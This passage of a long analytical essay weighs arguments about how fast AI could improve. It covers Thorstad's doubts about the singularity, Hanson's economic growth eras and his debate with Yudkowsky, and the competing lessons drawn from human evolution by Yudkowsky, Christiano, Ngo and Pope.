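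Thorstad's last criticism is of Bostrom's assumption that recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of ability, falls as machines improve. Thorstad infers that recalcitrance has been rising, because the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteen-fold. But that figure measures the effort needed for a doubling, not for one more unit. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors to a chip as one in 1971, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 160,000. Measured in hardware, recalcitrance therefore fell, though less steeply than Bostrom assumed. Thorstad's conclusion follows only if intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware, so this part of his case depends heavily on the evidence from chess, Go and weather.

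### Hanson's eras of growth

Thorstad considers a huge acceleration extraordinary. Robin Hanson thinks a few have already happened and expects another, but he doubts that it would come from one machine improving itself.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, estimated the output of the world economy over two million years. He found that it fits a few long periods of steady exponential growth, separated by much shorter transitions. His 2008 article, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives these rounded figures:

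| Era | Time for the economy to double | Growth compared with the era before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times as fast | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times as fast | 10 so far |

Hanson also describes an earlier era in which the largest animal brains doubled in size roughly every 34 million years. Most inventions, including writing and computers, did not change the growth rate of their era. If another transition resembled the last two, he writes, the economy would soon double every week to a month. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months instead. His shorter range fits his earlier model, in which industry's underlying doubling time is about six years.

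Hanson argues that no improvement to a single industry could cause such a jump in economic growth, because repeated improvements to one part of a system help the whole less and less. Even radical nanotechnology would mostly cut costs in manufacturing, which made up less than 10 per cent of the American economy. Wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could replace human workers would affect almost the whole economy. He expected these machines to be simulated human brains. They wouldn't need to be smarter than people to speed up growth, since companies could produce them much faster than parents can raise children, and the cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows. Hanson accepts that each technology has diminishing returns, but he still forecasts faster growth than almost any other economist.

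### The debate with Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They disagreed most over whether a single AI could go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. In a later book, quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), Hanson describes the scenario he doubts as one in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI software.

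Robin Hanson's best example is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would then help them build even better ones. In 1968 his team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if any small group could have got far ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, it should have been this one. Instead, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thinks this happened because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks innovation in general works this way. He also argued that ideas spread between groups. Farmers and manufacturers could copy each other, so no single group kept the gains from farming or industry.

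Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did not change the engineers' brains. He argued that in almost all of history, products improved while whatever designed them, natural selection or the human brain, stayed nearly the same. An AI that rewrote its own design would be improving the designer, so past growth rates are a poor guide to what it would do. Moore's law, for example, was the work of engineers who thought at human speed. He considered it obvious that engineers who thought a million times as fast would make faster progress, even if nobody could say how much faster.

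Hanson argued that if changes to the designer matter most, the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three jumps look similar in size. Yudkowsky replied that growth is a poor measure of how well something designs. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts better but eats more can replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves. That is a fair point, but it also weakens Yudkowsky's position. Hanson said that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his theory to the historical record, he needed some other data to justify his confidence.

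Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about when diminishing returns would set in. Yudkowsky accepted that they would eventually, but not near the human level, because human thinking has so many visible flaws. He guessed that cutting out the time scientists lose to false leads and silly ideas would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. His reply is convincing on speed, because flaws in human thinking are evidence of room for improvement but don't show how long it would take to build a mind without them.

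Yudkowsky and Hanson were closer on speed than their debate suggests. Yudkowsky said his argument would still work if the AI's rise took two years. Hanson wrote in a 2008 article that if the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign, and two years later it might have grown a millionfold. They mainly disagreed about whether one project would get far ahead or the whole economy would speed up together.

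### Which history to compare with

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Projecting that rate forward implies no explosion, while Hanson's view implies a sudden jump to an economy that doubles within weeks or months. Open Philanthropy offers another reading of the same history, in which growth sped up, on average, as the economy got bigger, rather than rising in steps. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent stagnation.

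We can't settle this from the data. Hanson's series has only 54 points, and the earliest are population estimates based on genetic evidence. His preferred model fits the series with an average error of 1.7 per cent, against 10 per cent for a simple hyperbola that became infinite in 2004. But the model implied that industrial growth was speeding up towards a doubling every six years, whereas the latest doubling took 19. Its sample dates for the next transition were 1976 and 1996. A researcher who had built his own growth model wrote in a comment on *does economic history point toward a singularity* that the data are so bad that we may learn no more from sophisticated mathematics than from an informal argument.

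*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* asks what rule of inference justifies Hanson in extending the trend. He bases it on only two jumps between economic eras, and their causes are still disputed. During the debate he gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the trend would not continue roughly as before. In a reply to *outside view as conversationhalter*, he also said that his case rests on much more than this projection.

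Hanson's history weakens Thorstad's claim about the burden of proof. If growth has already sped up at least 60-fold twice, another large acceleration isn't so extraordinary. But both accelerations were in population and output, and they took centuries or millennia. There is no historical precedent for intelligence rising a thousandfold within a few years, so those who predict that still bear the burden of proof, as Thorstad argues.

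### Thorstad's view in 2025

Thorstad still held his view in October 2025, when he recorded Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He complained that some people now defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis, on which AI will reach the human level but need not accelerate or go orders of magnitude further. He said this is an entirely different claim that needs a separate discussion. He acknowledged that other researchers had built models that contradict his conclusion, but said his critics seldom use them.

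He declined to predict how AI would develop and criticised both sceptics and enthusiasts for making forecasts without good grounds. He said that some sceptics claim AI will never do something, only for it to do so six months later. Hanson's forecasts show the same danger. AI Impacts reports that Hanson thought AI was probably at least a century away, which looks much too long given recent progress.

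Thorstad is right that the weaker claim differs from the stronger one, but people who care about superintelligence may not need the stronger one. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't mention orders of magnitude or accelerating growth. A machine could meet it if progress were fast for a limited period and then slowed down, and Thorstad's objections are weakest against such progress.

### How fast and how far

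Thorstad describes two kinds of physical limits. Some make progress slower and more expensive, but engineers can often find a way around them. For example, packing more transistors into a chip makes it harder to power without overheating, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Other limits are permanent because they come from the laws of physics. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, so engineers can't keep shrinking them for long.

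That ceiling applies to one way of building computers. On the figures Sotala cites, the physical limit on computation for a kilogram of matter is at least a million billion times what is needed to simulate a brain, so physical limits are no reason to expect machines to stop near the human level.

Thorstad's point about linear gains makes this headroom look smaller. A million billion is fifteen factors of ten, so if every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount of ability, the headroom amounts to fifteen equal steps. Nobody knows how large each step is compared with the gap between an average person and a genius. Better algorithms could add to the total. Still, if Thorstad is right about returns on computing power, ability would rise much more slowly, and in the end much less, than one would expect from the hardware figures.

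Bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas mainly affect speed, since even slow growth would eventually carry machines far beyond people if it lasted. The difficulty of finding ideas would also limit how far machines could improve if the gains shrank fast enough, for example if each were half the one before. The slowdown in chip research has been milder, with researchers achieving full doublings for four decades through steadily increasing effort.

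## What the evolution of humans from apes implies about speed

The figures on chips, crops and drugs cover periods when researchers' brains stayed the same. Human evolution is the only known case in which general intelligence rose a long way, so people who expect a fast takeoff often cite it. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees six or seven million years ago, which is recent given that complex animals have existed for 500 million years or so. Humans now number about eight billion and have been to the Moon, while there are only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.

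Whether the comparison applies to AI depends on what caused the human lead, which researchers dispute. The cause may be that human brains improved, that natural selection began to reward different abilities, or that people learned to accumulate knowledge. These explanations lead to different forecasts for AI.

### Why brains grew

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives the fullest argument from brain evolution to a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky asks how much ability a mind gets back when it invests its ability in improving itself. He compares this return to k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear reactor leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

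In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If a small share of the neutrons had not come out after a delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same k. The speed of an intelligence explosion would likewise depend on both how much each round of improvement gained and how long it took.

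Yudkowsky looks for evidence about the return in the fossils of hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. His argument goes as follows:

1. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Natural selection favours spending that much on a brain only if the same energy would do less good elsewhere, for example in the immune system.
2. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent. If extra thinking were of little use, the brain should shrink and the body should keep the savings.
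3. Hominid brains grew instead, until they were about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. So extra thinking must have stayed valuable, and better neural "software" must have made additional brain tissue worth more.
4. The fossils don't suggest that each improvement took far longer than the last. Yudkowsky puts 3.2 million years between the early hominid *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and us.
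5. Natural selection has no foresight, and hominids never used their growing intelligence to redesign their own brains. A mind that did so should improve faster.

Economists call the pattern in the third step the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, people sometimes spend more on it in total, because each unit of light is cheaper. But people whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less. Yudkowsky infers that hominids were like the people who spend more, and that more thinking still brought them large benefits.

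A sceptic could reply to the fourth step that improvements did get harder, but that selection for intelligence became much stronger and hid the difficulty. Yudkowsky responds with two standard formulas from population genetics. A mutation that gives its carriers a fraction s more surviving offspring has about a 2s chance of spreading to the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. The table applies these formulas to a population of 100,000 with 25-year generations.

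| Advantage from the mutation | Chance that it spreads to everyone | Generations needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 768 | 19,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 7,675 | 192,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 76,753 | 1.9 million |

If each improvement to the brain had brought only a tenth of the benefit of the one before, brain evolution would have almost stopped after a few steps. Since it continued, the benefits can't have shrunk that quickly.

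However, the formulas measure surviving offspring, not intelligence. If hominids competed mainly with each other for mates, someone only slightly cleverer than their rivals could have had many more children. Yudkowsky accepts that this would weaken his case, because a machine working on a scientific problem gains nothing extra from being slightly better than its competitors.

He also argues that if returns had been falling, other species should have nearly caught up with us by now. Many animals are poisonous, for example, and none has poison so good that it dominates the rest. But our species did have close competitors. Neanderthals and several other kinds of human lived at the same time, and our ancestors may have driven them out, so the lack of a rival today is poor evidence about returns.

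### What brain growth leaves open

Yudkowsky admits that the fourfold growth in brain size provides almost no quantitative evidence, because nobody can separate the effect of a larger brain from the effect of better software, and the most impressive results come from one species. In *New report*, the post that announced his paper, he warns against treating brain growth as a direct measure of how intelligence rises with size. The width of the birth canal may also have kept heads from growing larger, though he doubts that this was a firm limit, because Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours.

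He does conclude that higher intelligence did not require exponentially more hardware. If every equal gain in ability had needed a brain ten times larger, our ancestors couldn't have got from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* with a brain only a few times larger. This partly answers Thorstad, who expects each increase in machine ability to need a multiplication of computing power. Better software can increase ability without that multiplication, and probably did in hominids.

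Human brains may have grown for a reason other than better software. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has argued that cooking made it possible to sustain large brains, since the body gets more energy from cooked food than from raw. Easier access to energy could have made larger brains worthwhile even if their software had stayed the same. The software may have improved too, but the growth in size doesn't prove that it did.

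A deeper limit is that the fossils can't show how quickly machines would improve, though they may be evidence about the shape of the curve. If equal amounts of selection did produce equal gains in intelligence, a machine that put all its intelligence into improving itself would improve exponentially, as in Bostrom's case of constant recalcitrance. But we still wouldn't know whether the first doubling would take a day or a century. Yudkowsky himself allows that the climb to superintelligence could take anything from seconds to years.

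He also recognises that what is hard for natural selection may be easy for engineers. Freely rotating wheels have evolved only a handful of times, because a half-finished wheel is useless, but a person can picture the finished design and work towards it. Still, he would be astonished if engineers needed 80 years to build a machine as clever as *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach the human level. *Homo erectus* already had nearly all the parts of a human brain, and natural selection took far longer to produce those parts than to make the final changes.

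AI has not developed abilities in the order that evolution did. Language models learned to write essays without first learning to climb, forage or use their hands. A machine can be far more capable than *Homo erectus* in some ways and far less capable in others, so there may be no single point at which only the easy final changes remain.

### Better minds or more minds

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky objected to forecasts based on large numbers of copied human minds. His 2013 paper explains that he expects the smallest returns from having more minds, larger ones from making minds bigger or faster, and the largest from designing them better.

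He ranks speed above numbers because some steps have to wait for others, as in Amdahl's law. He ranks size above numbers because splitting one large brain into ten small ones that can communicate only by talking would probably make it worse at most intellectual problems. And he argues that better design must be worth more than any increase in numbers, since no number of chimpanzees could replace one human scientist.

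Yudkowsky says he offers part of this "with considerable handwaving". The point about chimpanzees is partly persuasive, but it compares untaught chimpanzees with a scientist who has 20 years of education. Some of the scientist's advantage comes from her brain and some from what other people have taught her. The ranking depends on how much comes from each, and the rest of the dispute is about that question.

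### Christiano's reply

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano answers the argument from human evolution by denying that natural selection was, in any useful sense, selecting for the ability to do science. A chimpanzee's survival depends on finding food, avoiding danger and getting on with other chimpanzees. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at technology or at passing on knowledge, but natural selection would not have favoured those changes until they helped individual animals to breed. Passing on knowledge gives very little to the individual who does it, despite the enormous benefit to the group.

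AI companies want their systems to be useful at every stage, and would adopt a change that made them more useful as soon as they found it. Christiano observes that features of a technology often change abruptly when nobody is trying to improve them, but tend to improve steadily when people work on them. He therefore expects the usefulness of AI to rise smoothly.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, compares this to a company that improves its products for years but forgets to have a sales department. When the chief executive finally sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. This jump could happen only because the company had neglected something obvious, and a company that cared about sales from the start would have grown more evenly.

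Christiano thought a gradual takeoff was more likely, but even that would be very fast by historical standards. Alexander reports that Christiano still saw about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff.

Yudkowsky replied that Christiano had not explained why human abilities are so broad. Brains that evolved to chip stone axes and outwit other people could later design nuclear power plants, and it took fairly few genetic changes to make that possible. He concluded that in some designs, a small change brings a very wide range of new abilities, whatever the designer was aiming at.

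This is a fair point, and Christiano's argument doesn't answer it. He explains why the jump came when it did, but if a small change can have such broad effects, AI researchers could come across one too. Because they would be looking for it, they would probably find it earlier and in a weaker form. Christiano persuaded Alexander that the comparison with chimpanzees should not carry much weight, and Alexander noticed that Yudkowsky kept returning to it after saying that people should stop arguing from analogies.

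### Could AI developers overlook something big?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that Christiano's argument contains two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is that AI developers will keep finding and using every simple change that would make their systems much more powerful. Ngo gave the first claim a probability of 50 per cent and the second 30 per cent, and stressed that both estimates were very rough. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15 per cent.

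He considered three reasons why other animals might lack advanced culture:

- It may not be very useful to a species until its memory, reasoning and social skills are good enough (40 per cent).
- It may be useful, but natural selection may not favour it directly, as Christiano says (45 per cent). Language, for instance, needs a listener as well as a speaker, and the listener has to be able to trust what the speaker says.
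- It may be too complicated for such a species to evolve (15 per cent).

The first and third would both favour a rapid rise in AI abilities, because a system that had slowly acquired the necessary background skills might then gain an important new one quickly. The second has its own difficulty. Chimpanzees sometimes help each other at a cost to themselves, so natural selection can overcome the problem of trust, perhaps by starting among relatives. If a simple form of culture would have been even more useful than this help, it is odd that such culture never appeared.

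Ngo's main objection is that human researchers also overlook things. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simple neural networks, much of the field dismissed the approach that today's leading systems use. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen a species with culture would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it.

He adds that researchers set up a training process for modern AI systems rather than designing them in detail. The process adjusts billions of numbers that nobody fully understands, so researchers may fail to notice what is missing. They may also train a system on whatever is easy to measure and hope that other skills follow. They would then be selecting for the wrong thing, much as natural selection did.

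How much a late discovery matters depends on whether it multiplies the effect of computing power or replaces it. An idea that makes every processor twice as productive adds the work of one more processor if researchers have one, and of a thousand more if they have a thousand. If researchers overlooked such an idea for ten years while their computers grew, it would produce a larger jump than if they had found it at once. If ideas mainly replace computing power, for example by letting programmers build in knowledge that the machine would otherwise have to work out, growing computers will have made up for most of the missing idea. Ngo thought that AI had probably moved away from ideas that replace computing power and towards ideas that multiply its effect.

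His 30 per cent is a little unfair to Christiano's view, since it refers to developers finding every simple and powerful change. Progress could still be fairly smooth if they missed a few and found them some years late. Ngo also notes that people can fill the gaps in what an AI system does, so a system with serious weaknesses can still be useful, whereas an animal has to do everything for itself or die. This is a reason to expect smoother progress in AI than in evolution. After weighing these arguments, he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

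### Apes, toddlers and neurons

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tests about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two quantities was larger, the children and the chimpanzees got about 68 per cent right. On social tests, which included learning a solution by watching someone else, the children got about 74 per cent right, the chimpanzees 36 and the orangutans 33. If human brains were simply much better than those of apes, the children should have beaten the chimpanzees on the physical tests too.

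This suggests that people start life with a special ability to learn from others and that much of their advantage in other areas comes later. An obvious weakness of the study is that a human ran the tests, which may have made them easier for children to understand than for chimpanzees. Most of the chimpanzees were also older than the children, so similar scores on the physical tests don't show that the two species have similar potential.

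Counts of brain cells point in a similar direction. The figures below are Herculano-Houzel's, and those for the chimpanzee are approximate.

| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkey | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 28 billion | about 6 to 7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

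Alexander writes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but that only the second increase had dramatic results. On these figures, the second increase was smaller, about threefold compared with more than fourfold for the first. The elephant has the most neurons, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a part of the brain best known for controlling movement.

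So the number of neurons can't account for the human lead unless something unusual happens at about our level. One possibility is that a threefold increase took our ancestors past a threshold. AI companies have often increased the size of their systems by much more than that. GPT-3, for example, had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. If AI has a similar threshold, a single new generation of models could cross it. But most increases don't, since many large ones have already produced useful improvements that were much smaller than the difference between a chimpanzee and a person.

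### Knowledge that builds up

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success*, and the biologist Kevin Laland, in *Darwin's Unfinished Symphony*, argue that humans are ahead of other apes mainly because culture accumulates. Each generation learns what earlier ones knew and adds a little. One of Henrich's examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who died of hunger in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local plant, but did not know how to prepare it safely, and their intelligence did not make up for that missing knowledge.

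Culture builds up only if people copy accurately. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland which suggests that small gains in accuracy can matter a great deal. If each person who learns a skill copies it correctly with probability p, and then teaches one other person, the first failure comes on average at copy number 1/(1 − p). Raising accuracy from 50 to 55 per cent only moves the failure from the 2nd copy to between the 2nd and 3rd, but raising it from 90 to 95 per cent moves it from the 10th to the 20th, and at 99 per cent it comes at the 100th. If a species slowly became better at imitation, little would change for a long time, and then it would begin to keep skills for many generations.

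The effect is sharper when each person teaches several others. Suppose everyone who has a skill teaches two people. If each learner succeeds 45 per cent of the time, each skilled person leaves 0.9 skilled successors on average, and the skill dies out. At 55 per cent, they leave 1.1, and the skill can spread. These averages work like k in Fermi's reactor, so as learning steadily improves, a population can go from losing its discoveries to keeping them.

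Population size matters too. *Cultural inheritance and technological evolution* (2024), a note in the archaeology journal Antiquity, describes a hypothetical early group that finds metallic copper in the remains of a campfire. The discovery would probably die out, because the group has no use for metal objects and there are too few people to keep producing copper.

Culture explains the timing of human success better than brain growth does. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but people began farming only around 12,000 years ago and writing some 5,000 years ago. Human brains changed little over that time, while the population and its knowledge grew enormously.

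Individual brains still matter, because culture can store an idea only if somebody can have it and others can learn it. Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees wouldn't understand linear algebra in a million years even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. He thinks writing and intelligence were both necessary for nuclear weapons, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the credit belongs to each.

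He takes more seriously the worry that culture was a one-time gain. If humans got most of their lead by going from almost no shared knowledge to a lot of it, machines can't repeat that gain, because they will start with everything we know. He answers that people may have only just crossed that threshold. Unlike people, AI systems could copy complete skills to each other, as if thousands of Einsteins could read each other's minds. He notes that the printing press seems to have had very large effects, though it only made an existing kind of sharing cheaper.

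Yudkowsky also raises the counterargument that going from no sharing to a little could be worth far more than going from a little to nearly perfect sharing. Text already passes on many facts without error, so perfect copying would help most with skills that people find hard to put into words, such as a good researcher's sense of which problem to try next. Nobody knows how much of the difficulty of research lies in these skills.

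### Pope's argument

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, used the cultural account to reject the analogy altogether in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in AI abilities, which some researchers expect because human abilities seem to have made a similar leap. Pope's essay won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest.

He starts from the difference between evolution and learning. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it has learned is lost when it dies, and it passes on only its genes. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Once people could pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learned, culture could advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. Human abilities rose quickly because a huge amount of learning that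 had previously been lost began to accumulate, which didn't require any sudden improvement in individual brains.

The figure of 100,000 is only illustrative, since nobody knows how to compare an adjustment in a brain with a change in a gene pool. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If people passed on only one part in ten million, culture would still be more than 100 times as fast.

Pope then argues that AI developers don't waste work on this scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result, rather than training millions of small systems for a lifetime each, deleting them, and keeping only a slight change to the design. They usually train each new model from scratch, which throws away some earlier work, but the loss is small because each model uses much more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as the one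 before, all the earlier models together would have used a ninth as much as the newest. Recovering all of that work would be like having 11 per cent more computing power, whereas Pope attributes a 100,000-fold gain to culture.

He does not conclude that a fast takeoff is impossible. AI systems could speed up AI research, or seek out new data that teaches them useful skills, for example by running and analysing biology experiments faster than people can. He expects both to be less abrupt than the start of human culture, and thinks we should predict them from what we know about AI, without reference to apes.

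### Replies to Pope

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope's standard is too strict. If we had to ignore every historical case whose mechanism we understood and did not find in AI, we would have to throw out almost all the comparisons used in forecasting, including the ones that sceptics like. Pope replied in the comments that two cases can look alike but have completely different causes, and that we then can't learn about one from the other. In his essay he had imagined a car maker whose cars blow up because it uses landmines as hubcaps, which gives other car makers no reason to worry about their own cars.

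Pope is right that if lost learning explains the whole human jump, and AI training doesn't lose learning in that way, the jump is no evidence about AI. But his claim that we know what explains the jump is weak.

Other animals also pass on some of what they learn. Young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their mothers, and beavers take over dams that earlier generations built. In two areas of the monkey brain, about 10 per cent of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees the same action, which may help it to imitate. If many species can pass on learning that would otherwise be lost, Pope needs to explain why only humans benefited so much from it. His defenders can reply that in other species each generation only relearns the same few skills, while human knowledge keeps growing. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain what allowed human knowledge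 to keep growing. If the cause was a small change, such as the beginnings of grammar, then a small change to AI systems might also have very large effects.

AI training probably has comparable waste, too. A chatbot can work out something new with a user, but the result is lost to later conversations unless someone saves it in notes or uses it for further training. Many copies of the model may also be solving similar problems without learning from each other. An efficient way for a model to keep what all its copies learned would resemble the start of culture. The gain would not be 100,000-fold if most of what the copies learned was already in the training data, but it could be large if they were doing original research.

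### What each explanation predicts for AI

The explanations overlap, but they differ in what they lead us to expect.

| If humans pulled ahead mainly because... | AI progress should... | A sign that this is happening would be... |
|---|---|---|
| better neural software made more brain worth having | speed up once AI systems can improve their own methods | a new design that gains much more from extra computing power than older ones did |
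| natural selection began to reward different abilities | be fairly smooth, since developers want usefulness throughout | weaker systems doing much of a job before stronger ones do all of it |
| copying became accurate enough for knowledge to build up | jump if AI systems cross a similar threshold among themselves | many copies together making discoveries that last and lead to others |
| learning stopped going to waste at death | show no jump of the same kind, though research by AI could still speed it up | steady gains from larger training runs, with any acceleration coming from AI's own work |

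The evidence from toddlers and the long delay before farming support the cultural explanation most. Under that explanation, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is a poor guide to what a somewhat larger or better artificial brain would do, because so much of the gap comes from knowledge that language models receive in training. Yudkowsky's evidence still counts against the view that returns on intelligence must fall steeply at about the human level, since the evolution of hominid brains shows no sign of such a fall up to that point.

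For forecasting, the most important difference between early humans and AI is how long each round of improvement takes. A useful gene needed hundreds of generations to spread, and a new farming method could take centuries to cross a continent. A company can install an improved model on all its computers within days, so even modest improvements could add up quickly, provided that finding each one doesn't take years.

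## How far apart ordinary and exceptional human minds are

Comparisons with chimpanzees are, at most, evidence about AI's progress up to the human level. People also disagree about how long AI would then take to go from the ability of an average person to that of a genius. It might happen almost at once, or it might take years. The longer it takes, the more time people have to study and use AI that is helpful but not yet more capable than they are.

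### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* describes two lines he used to draw in lectures. The first shows the everyday view of intelligence, with the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right. The second starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, and then continues far to the right. He argues that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, and that a chimpanzee couldn't tell which was cleverer. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the second line in 2006, he said Einstein should be far off to the right.

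The line has no units, so the two men may have had different quantities in mind. Yudkowsky was comparing brain designs. If the line measured contributions to physics instead, Einstein would be far from nearly everyone, and the village idiot would be next to the chimpanzee.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that Einstein is probably closer to a village idiot than to a superintelligence, as Brundage (2015) notes in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. Bostrom also says that a dumb person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds" (quoted on organism.earth).

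The picture assumes a long stretch to the right of Einstein, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio questioned that assumption. In an interview that Brundage quotes, he suggested that AI may run into a wall because problems become exponentially more complex, and that human intelligence may face the same wall. He thought this could explain why whales and elephants, with their larger brains, aren't superintelligent. A simpler explanation for elephants is that nearly all their neurons are in the cerebellum. The case that intelligence can go far beyond the human level also rests on other evidence, such as the limits of skulls and neurons, so it doesn't depend on the picture.

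Many readers took the picture as a forecast of how fast AI would improve. In the Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander imagines AI reaching the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030. He writes that, for all anyone knows, it could then match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

### Why Einstein had no extra machinery

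*The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, also from 2008, gives Yudkowsky's biological argument that complicated abilities are nearly universal and that people differ mostly in the details. He later used this conclusion against Chollet. Complicated abilities evolve one gene at a time. Suppose gene B is useful only to animals that have gene A. While A is rare, B hardly ever helps, so it doesn't spread. B becomes common only after nearly every animal has A, and a gene that depends on both can spread only after B is common. By the time dozens of genes work together, the whole species has them.

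The argument comes from evolutionary psychology. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) used it in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* to explain how people can share one human nature even though everyone's genes are different.

People can differ in small genetic variations, which Yudkowsky compares to slightly smoother feathers in a species where every bird has wings. Einstein may have had a dozen fairly common variants that happened to work well together. If he carried one copy of each, his child would inherit about half of them and have a 1 in 4,096 chance of inheriting all twelve.

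The rule isn't quite as strict as Yudkowsky makes it. A commenter on the essay noted that B can spread when only 20 per cent of the population has A, because B still brings a fifth of its full benefit on average. A species can also keep several forms of a trait if each does best while it is rare. These exceptions allow for inherited differences in personality, but hardly for a mental organ that only geniuses have. So Yudkowsky is probably right that the village idiot and Einstein had nearly the same brain design, but that doesn't mean engineers could easily get from one level of intelligence to the other.

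### Better designs and better copies

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace accepts that human brains are nearly identical, but argues that the cleverest people may have better copies of the same design.

She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow car may be a fast one with a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix because somebody has already done the hard work of designing a rocket car. An inventor whose own car is still slower than all of these has yet to finish that work, which may take two centuries. The small differences between the fast and slow cars are therefore a poor reason for the inventor to expect to overtake them all soon.

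Harmful mutations could cause some of the differences in intelligence between people. New ones arise in every generation, and natural selection gradually removes them. In a simple model, if each person is born with U new harmful mutations, and each mutation reduces the number of surviving children by a fraction s, the average person carries U/s of them. If U is 1 and s is 1 per cent, the average is 100. Chance would make the number vary with a standard deviation of about 10, so some people would carry 80 and others 120. This spread depends on the mutation rate and the strength of selection, so it would be the same however hard it was to improve the brain's underlying design.

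Grace gives the example of a dead brain, which can have nearly the same structure as a living one. AI passed the level of a dead person years ago, and nobody took that as a sign that it would soon pass the level of a living one. A commenter objected that electrical activity is what matters, and dead brains lack it. Grace answered that clever and less clever brains must also differ in important ways that their structure doesn't reveal.

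The same commenter asked whether computers might soon become better copies of an existing design. Grace thought it would be strange if a field working so hard had a good design but only broken versions of it. Something like this has happened, though. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been training language models on far too little text for their size. Because their own model, Chinchilla, had learned from more text, it beat a model four times its size that used the same computing power. The gain was valuable, but much smaller than the gap between a mediocre mind and a brilliant one.

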